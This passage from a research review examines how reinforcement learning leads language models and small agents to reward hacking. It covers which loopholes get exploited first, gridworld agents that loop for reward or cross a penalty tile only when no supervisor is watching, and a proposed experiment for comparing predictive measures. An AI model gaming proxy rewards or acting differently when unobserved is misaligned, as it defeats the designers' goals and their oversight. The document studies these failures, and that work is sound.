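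Prime Intellect's experiment can't support its conclusion that no exploit is rare enough to be safe, because even "Tuesday" would have appeared about 20 times in 12,800 outputs at its starting rate. The lowest rates are also uncertain. They exactly match one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories, so the order of the last three words could be due to chance.

A pattern's starting rate, meaning how often the model produces it before training, matters only if the pattern is rewarded. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* multiplies this rate by how often the judge accepted the pattern, also measured before training, to get the pattern's exposure. Exploitation took off in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure took off first. The acceptance rate alone correctly predicted the first pattern in six of these runs, and the starting rate alone did so in two.

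Exposure predicted only which pattern came first. In four further runs with two planted patterns, the more common pattern came first, but the judge accepted the other more often. In three of those runs, the other pattern later replaced the first. We would expect this from the reweighting formula, because the more common pattern starts ahead, but the pattern with the higher reward overtakes it if training continues and the model still samples the higher-reward pattern.

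These exploits increased sharply only on hard problems. The untrained model solved about 17% of the hard problems and 76% of the easy ones. The training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On hard problems, an accepted exploit was often the only answer in its group to receive any reward, and its effect on the model was about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems.

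The two kinds of problem also show why treating each output separately can be misleading. If a model could adjust its answers to each problem independently, correct answers and accepted exploits would tie, and correct answers would usually keep their lead even on the hard problems. But a model can use "{" on every problem, whereas each correct answer works on only one. The relevant comparison is therefore between the habit of writing "{", which earns a reward whenever the judge accepts it (63% of the time for one judge), and the habit of making an honest attempt, which earns one only when the model solves the problem. The experimenters found that comparing each pattern's acceptance rate with that of the model's ordinary answers identified which patterns would become common better than exposure did.

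Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, carried out 325 runs on coding problems with two planted loopholes and recorded the first step at which at least half of the outputs were exploits. Some models that produced exploits more often at the start took longer to reach that step. For the same starting model, the step also changed with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem. More attempts made it earlier, as one would expect if discovering the exploits is the bottleneck.

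These results are compatible because Prime Intellect compared words within one model and one task, while Deng and colleagues compared different models and training set-ups. A starting rate can help rank the loopholes in one run without showing which of two runs will go wrong first.

Deng and colleagues then built a simulator that leaves out the network's weights. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and anything else, and it uses real runs to estimate how a reward on one problem changes these probabilities on others. After fitting it to ten runs of a small model, they predicted the typical takeover step for a larger model to within 11.3%. Estimating that step from five real runs of the larger model gave an error of 23.5%, because repeated runs vary so much. The simulator needs runs in the same environment with the same loophole, so it can't predict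 whether training will produce an exploit that nobody has seen a model use.

### Language models in gridworlds

Gridworlds are closer to the cleaning robot, because researchers can define both rewards exactly. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts the nine AI Safety Gridworlds, which DeepMind researchers published in 2017, into text. In five of the tasks, the agent's reward differs from a hidden reward that reflects what the designers wanted. These two rewards correspond to our proxy and true returns.

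Further training used two of the five tasks. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps, but it can also collect reward by stepping back and forth over a single arrow tile. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden reward always includes that penalty. The other three tasks involve an off switch, a box that can get permanently stuck when the agent pushes it, and tomato plants that the agent can either water or merely make look watered.

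Çağatan and Zhao first tested four large models without training them on the tasks. They told the models which moves were available but not the goal. On the tomato task, GPT-5-mini had an average proxy return of 13.3 and a true return of 3.4. In Boat Race it fell into the back-and-forth loop, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. A high true return wasn't always a good sign, since the same Qwen model did very well on the off-switch task because it mistook the switch for something to collect and walked into it.

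They then trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the proxy reward of four tasks. They report average returns but not the percentage of episodes in which a model cheated, either before or after training. The table shows results for the two larger models on the two tasks where the rewards differ.

| Task and model size | Proxy return before | True return before | Proxy return after | True return after |
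|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race, 7 billion | −24.2 | −23.1 | about 22 | about 0 |
| Boat Race, 14 billion | −35.2 | −28.7 | about 22 | about 0 |
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion | −50.0 | −56.0 | about 25 | about 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | −62.5 | −62.5 | about 40 | about 25 |

The third row covers only two of three runs because the other made little progress, and budget limits ended the 14-billion-parameter runs early. Çağatan and Zhao stress that training widened the gap between the two returns, but the true return also rose in every row. Training on the proxy made these models better at the tasks, but they still fell well short of what the designers wanted.

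They attribute this to the models starting out too competent. A language model can read the grid and head for the nearest reward, so it settles on a locally rewarding strategy before trying anything else. Several attempts to make the models explore more failed. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the outcome, and neither a longer memory of past moves nor a training method that assigns credit to individual steps made a difference. A small bonus for randomness didn't help on these two tasks, and a large one made the models incoherent.

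The failed remedies are good evidence that the models get stuck, but weaker evidence that competence is the cause. All the starting models performed near the bottom of the scale, and the study includes no randomly initialised network for comparison. The Boat Race result also has a simpler explanation. The trained models earned a proxy return of about 22 from the loop, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24.1 by completing laps. The proxy barely distinguishes the two strategies, so whichever one a model samples first is likely to persist. A count of high scorers couldn't settle whether this explanation is right, but the rates at which the starting models looped or completed laps might. Çağatan and Zhao don't report those rates.

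Using larger models didn't prevent reward exploits in these two tasks. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) had earlier found that more capable reinforcement learning agents often earned higher proxy returns and lower true returns than weaker ones. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tested how well language models understood what their evaluator would accept and how to exploit it. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.10 on this test and exploited the reward 8% of the time. Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families scored 0.60 to 0.65 and exploited it 45% to 50% of the time. These figures come from the end of training, so they can't show whether the understanding or the exploitation came first.

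### Are exploits sharper than intended solutions?

A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely affect its return, and sharp if they reduce it a lot. Flat solutions tend to fill more of the weight space. If exploits were usually sharper than intended solutions, parameter volume would favour the intended ones.

Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacking often corresponds to sharp peaks. They assume that similar outputs have similar true rewards. So if the proxy reward changes abruptly between two similar outputs, it must be wrong about at least one of them. A policy on a sharp peak is more likely to produce such pairs. Their proof covers policies that choose from a continuous range of actions with Gaussian noise, so it doesn't apply to language models.

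In their experiments, they trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems, with another model as the judge. Without a penalty, its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With a penalty for leaving the starting policy, it reached 55.5%, and with a penalty on the size of the gradient, which pushes training towards flatter regions, it reached 67.8%. When they trained a smaller model without a penalty, its gradient grew as the exploitation began.

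A growing gradient could have another cause, though. Suppose a share p of outputs are exploits that earn Δ more than the rest. As the log-odds of exploiting increase, the average reward rises at a rate of Δ·p·(1 − p). That rate is largest when exploits make up half of all outputs and tiny when they make up almost none or almost all of them. Any behaviour that spreads quickly would therefore make the gradient grow and then shrink, whether or not it ended on a sharp peak. Prime Intellect saw the corresponding pattern in its planted-word runs, where the hidden reward varied most within a group of outputs when roughly half of them contained the word.

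Ackermann and colleagues also measured sharpness directly during a summarising task, by making 32 random changes to the weights and recording the largest drop in reward. Sharpness and the reward model's errors fell together in the later part of each round of training. This result links sharpness to an inaccurate reward within one run, but it doesn't compare an exploit with the intended solution. The researchers acknowledge that their method might encourage exploitation if a proxy has flat peaks in the wrong places. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) offers a similar account for image generators, but there "sharp" means that small changes to an image produce large changes in reward. That kind of sharpness has no direct bearing on volume in weight space.

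No published experiment seems to have compared the flatness in weight space of an exploit and an intended policy that have similar proxy returns. No general rule can hold, because the cleaning robot's exploit "c" has as much parameter volume as the intended policy in the basic threshold unit.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory gives a more precise version of flatness. It is a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings do the same thing. Its main quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. Around a given solution, the volume of weights that perform within ε of it shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε falls. When λ is small, a relatively large region performs nearly as well, and the solution counts as simple in this theory.

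Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the theory to reinforcement learning. They replace prediction error with regret, the amount by which a policy's return falls short of the best possible. In its simplest form, their idealised learner prefers the region of weight space with the lowest value of

n·G + λ·log n

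where n is the number of episodes and G is the regret of the best policy in the region. Suppose a simple policy has a regret of 0.1 and a λ of 5, while a more complex one has no regret and a λ of 15. The learner prefers the simple policy until about 650 episodes and the complex one after that.

They tested this prediction in a gridworld where an agent looks for cheese, which is most often in the top-left corner. The agent first moved up and left at random, then headed reliably for the top-left region, and finally went straight to the cheese wherever it was. At each transition, regret fell and the estimated λ rose. The result supports the idea that deep reinforcement learning moves from simple policies to complex ones, at least in one small environment.

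For exploits, the regret in the formula would be regret under the proxy. If an exploit and the intended policy both have the best possible proxy return, the formula distinguishes them only by λ. With invented λ values of 5 for the exploit and 7 for the intended policy, the exploit's advantage after n episodes would be roughly n² to one, or a million to one after 1,000 episodes. More training would then strengthen the preference for the exploit, because no episode would provide evidence against it. Nobody seems to have measured λ for an exploit and an intended policy in the same environment.

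In the theory, the initial distribution over weights adds only a term that matters less as n grows, whereas in the reweighting formula the starting policy multiplies the odds of an exploit at every β. The idealised learner can also move to any region of weight space as soon as that region becomes the most probable, which a real training run can't do. But even the idealised learner evaluates each new policy using recorded episodes from earlier policies, so if none of those episodes contains the exploit, it has no evidence that the exploit would earn a high reward.

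## How can an enumerable environment test the measures against each other?

The cleaning robot has only sixteen policies, so an experimenter could train it many times and check which measure best predicts where it ends up. The experiment has six steps:

1. List every policy and calculate its proxy and true returns.
2. Mark the high scorers, and mark which of them are exploits.
3. Calculate each policy's weight under every measure. Dividing the weights of the high scorers by their total gives the predicted probability that a run ending among the high scorers ends in a particular policy.
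4. Train the same network many times, changing only the random seed.
5. Check each trained robot's action on all four observations, and record which policy it follows.
6. Score each measure by the log-probability it gave to the recorded policies.

If nᵢ runs end in policy i and a measure gives that policy probability qᵢ, the score is

log-likelihood = Σ nᵢ · ln qᵢ

Scores are zero or negative, and higher is better. If one measure scores 1 higher than another, the recorded policies were about 2.7 times as probable under it. The true training distribution has the highest average score. If training produces policy i with probability pᵢ and a measure assigns it probability qᵢ, the measure's average score is lower than that maximum by Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) per run, which is zero only if q equals p.

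For the single threshold unit, step 3 requires only the solid angles. For larger networks, the experimenter can use random weight guessing. *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (2026) reviews this method as a way to measure task difficulty.

Step 1 limits the size of the environment. A robot with N binary sensors and two actions has 2^(2ᴺ) policies, which is 65,536 for four sensors and about 4.3 billion for five. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) treats listing every function as impossible for five or more inputs and samples random functions instead. Random sampling wouldn't work well here because it could miss a rare exploit that training often finds.

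### An example with invented counts

Suppose a threshold unit controls the robot and 100 runs end among the high scorers. The counts below are invented, but the predictions come from the weights in the earlier sections.

| Policy | Runs (invented) | Uniform count | Parameter volume | Program weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d (intended) | 40 | 25% | 43.4% | 44.4% |
| d and c | 35 | 25% | 13.2% | 11.2% |
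| c | 25 | 25% | 43.4% | 44.4% |
| d equals c | 0 | 25% | 0 | 0.002% |
| **Log-likelihood** | | −138.6 | −125.0 | −129.5 |

Parameter volume scores best. It assigns the outcomes more than 80 times the probability that program weight does, and about 800,000 times the probability that the uniform count does.

Parameter volume still describes these runs poorly. It predicts that about 13 of the 100 will end in "d and c", with a standard deviation of 3.4, but 35 did. A measure that predicted the observed shares exactly would score −108.1. Parameter volume scores 17 lower, a gap larger than its lead over the uniform count.

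The exploit fraction hides this error. Parameter volume predicts that 56.6% of runs end in exploits, close to the observed 60 out of 100, but only because it predicts too many runs in "c" and too few in "d and c", and the two errors nearly cancel. An experimenter who recorded only whether each run ended in an exploit could barely distinguish parameter volume from program weight, because their scores would be −67.5 and −67.7.

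The uniform count does badly only because it gives a quarter of its weight to "d equals c", which a threshold unit can't compute. A uniform count over the three high-scoring policies that the unit can compute would score −109.9, far better than parameter volume. In this example, parameter volume correctly identifies which policies are possible but mispredicts how often training produces each one.

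Parameter volume's lead over program weight is also misleading. The two measures make such similar predictions that, even if parameter volume were exactly right, an average of about 1,400 runs would be needed to favour it by 20 to 1. Here 100 runs favour it by more than 80 to 1, because "d and c" was much more common than either measure predicted and parameter volume predicted a slightly higher share for it than program weight did.

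### Choices that could change the winner

If the experimenter scores each measure by its shares of all sixteen policies, the same 100 runs give −170.3 for program weight, −277.3 for the uniform count and −345.4 for parameter volume. Parameter volume drops from first to last because only 11% of random threshold units are high scorers. It is fairer to compare the measures by their shares of high scorers, because training selects for a high proxy return and we would expect trained units to do better than random ones.

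The experimenter should still report how many runs never reached a high-scoring policy. Mingard and colleagues discarded runs that failed to fit all the training images within a fixed number of steps. For the robot, discarding such runs could bias the result if runs heading for the intended policy failed more often than those heading for exploits.

Any proxy threshold above the intended policy's score leaves only "d and c", so the experiment can't distinguish between the measures. A threshold of −3e would add three policies that each clean on three observations.

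Stopping time alone can change the winner. We found earlier that runs of the sigmoid version of the robot split evenly between "d" and "c" if training stops at the first high score, but all end in "d and c" if it continues.

| Where 100 runs end | Uniform count | Parameter volume | Program weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| the invented counts | −138.6 | **−125.0** | −129.5 |
| first high score: 50 in "d", 50 in "c" | −138.6 | −83.5 | **−81.2** |
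| continued training: 100 in "d and c" | **−138.6** | −202.1 | −219.2 |

Each measure scores best once, so the experimenter should choose several stopping points in advance and report the scores at each. Mingard and colleagues did something similar by continuing some runs for 64 passes through the data after the network stopped making training errors.

Stopping very early causes a different problem, because the agent may not have learned enough to hack. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tests a method for preventing reward hacking in an environment small enough to solve exactly with a table. Its pilot runs had 768 to 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original study. The paper warns that some of these runs may have shown no reward hacking only because training was too short, since "an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack".

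None of the three measures depends on the learning rate or the order of the training data, but the results of training can. Large steps could take the robot from "always clean" to "d and c" without passing through "d" or "c". Mingard and colleagues found that changing the batch size changed how often training found each function, and that adjusting the learning rate could compensate. In the coding experiments of Deng and colleagues, training on the easiest problems first led to earlier exploitation than many other orders did. Four orders they designed using their simulator delayed the takeover by 96.6% on average, compared with four standard orders. An experimenter should therefore repeat the robot's runs under several settings, since the measure that predicts best might change with the learning rate.

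Exploration matters if the robot learns from sampled actions instead of an exact gradient. With too little exploration, many runs that would otherwise have moved on to "d and c" could remain at "d". Running the experiment with each method would show how much of the result comes from exploration.

The details of the network and the programming language leave the most room for adjusting a measure after the fact. If c is 1 when the camera is off, parameter volume gives "d and c" more weight, and its score on the invented counts rises from −125.0 to −111.3. Adding a token for visible dirt to the programming language raises the score of program weight from −129.5 to −110.6. Each increase is larger than the original gap between the two scores. The network in step 3 must therefore match the trained one in its architecture, input coding and initial weights. No such rule determines the programming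 language, so the experimenter has to choose one before seeing any results.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* took this precaution in ten additional runs, recording beforehand a prediction of which loophole the model would exploit first. In four of those runs, a rule blocked one pattern, and the prediction was right in three. Predicting from the judge's acceptance rate alone would have failed in all four. The other six runs had two planted patterns each, and the predictions were right in all six.

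### Observed policies with zero weight

Parameter volume gives "d equals c" zero weight, so if one run ended there, the measure's score would be minus infinity, however well it predicted the other 99. The right response depends on why the weight is zero.

A single threshold unit can't compute "d equals c", so a run that did so would mean that the experimenter had made a mistake, perhaps by calculating the weights for a different network. But if the weight is estimated from random draws, a weight of zero may only mean that the policy is rare. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* uses Jeffreys smoothing, which adds half an occurrence to each count, so a pattern that never appears in 4,000 samples has an estimated rate of about 0.012%. Deng and colleagues replace zero probabilities with a small positive value, and Mingard and colleagues plot functions missing from one sample at a minimum frequency.

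The experimenter could also mix every measure with a small uniform share, such as 1%, chosen in advance. With a 1% share, parameter volume still scores −125.0 on the invented counts, and a run that ended in "d equals c" would lower its score by about 6. With a 0.01% share, that run would lower it by 10.6, so the experimenter should report results for more than one share.

Smoothing shouldn't be used to excuse a wrong prediction. For example, an initialisation with b at exactly zero gives "d and c" no weight, but 35 of the invented runs, more than a third, end at that policy. Mixing in 1% makes the score finite, but it is still very low, at −255.1, as it should be when the prediction is this wrong.

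### How many seeds a rare exploit needs

If a fraction p of runs end in an exploit, the experimenter needs about 3/p runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. That is 22 runs for an exploit with a 13% share and about 300 for one with a 1% share. Program weight gives "d equals c" a share so small that the experimenter would need more than 100,000 runs to expect to see it.

Runs without an exploit can be informative too. If the uniform count were right, the chance of 100 runs without a single "d equals c" would be about one in three trillion. But that result would barely help us choose between parameter volume and program weight, because both predict it.

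The runs also need to be independent. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, 33 of the 36 main runs began from three fine-tuned models, so runs from the same model shared its initial tendencies. The paper therefore also counts results by starting model, adding six models from the runs with two planted patterns. Exposure correctly identified the first exploited pattern for all nine models.

### Experiments with many seeds

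Researchers have run steps 4 and 5 in other settings, often with training data that fits several rules equally well. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a small maze. In the main experiment, they rewarded agents for reaching a yellow line, then tested them with two objects, one matching the line's colour and the other its shape. The training reward couldn't distinguish the possible solutions, as with the robot's "d" and "c".

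They first trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds. Given a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, which suggests they had learned to follow colour rather than shape. But when the line was green, many chose it while others still chose the gem. Images represent yellow as a mixture of red and green, so an agent can recognise a yellow line through either colour channel. In a version with black backgrounds, agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one.

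A count of two possible goals, "colour" and "shape", would have missed this split because it follows from how the images encode colour. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek couldn't explain why another 100 agents, trained on a red line, which is visible in only one channel, split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem.

The experimenters also trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. One case in 512 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.005% to 1.1%, so it can't test a precise prediction. They also found this agent by searching the results for unusual behaviour. Listing the policies in advance would avoid this selection.

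More recently, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, 2025) trained 270 transformers to classify strings of parentheses. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses was also properly nested, so checking either property gave the correct label. The test strings, such as ")(", had equal numbers but weren't properly nested. The models covered 18 configurations, each trained with five sets of starting weights and three data orders.

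All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training, but they disagreed on the test strings. Of the 66 that followed the counting rule perfectly, 61 had one layer, five had three and none had two. Only three networks followed the nesting rule perfectly. Another 18 classified the test strings by their first symbol, although that rule would have produced many errors on the training data. Changing only the starting weights or only the data order could change accuracy on the test strings by over 90 percentage points. Networks that came to follow the nesting rule generally took longer to do so, which is another reason to record more than one stopping point.

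Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, favoured counting in networks with one or three layers and nesting in those with two. This is a problem for parameter volume calculated from the starting distribution. Weight decay doesn't change that distribution, so the prediction would be the same with or without it, but the training results differed.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues' *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) compared the results of training with rough measures of both volume and description length. They trained image classifiers on pictures of simple shapes in which colour, scale, shape and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. Across ten sets of starting weights, three kinds of network consistently relied on colour most. One kind also used the other cues to some extent, in the order scale, shape, orientation.

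"Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?" estimates a cue's description length by the size of the smallest network that can learn it. That size was about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for scale, 17,600 for shape and over 273,000 for orientation. The networks preferred the cues in the same order, with colour first. To estimate volume, the paper perturbs the weights of a network that relies on one cue, retrains it and checks whether it still relies on that cue. This ranks shape above scale but otherwise gives the same order. The volume estimate is partly circular because it depends on training, and the volume is supposed to predict the result of training. Neither estimate gives a probability for each cue, so they can't be scored by log-likelihood.

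When researchers can't list all the solutions, they can sometimes sort trained networks into classes. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks trained with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions, which fell into a handful of classes. Classes defined after training can describe the results, but a fair test requires each measure to assign probabilities to the classes before training.

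No published study appears to have carried out the full comparison on reward exploits. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that two training algorithms produced individual Boolean functions about as often as random weights did. Mingard and colleagues made the same comparison on a larger scale, and the Wang–Landau study compared only the accuracy of the two kinds of network. None of this work included a proxy with a loophole. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* comes closest because it tests several predictions against actual reward exploits, but it bases those predictions on the starting model and the judge rather than on any of the three measures.
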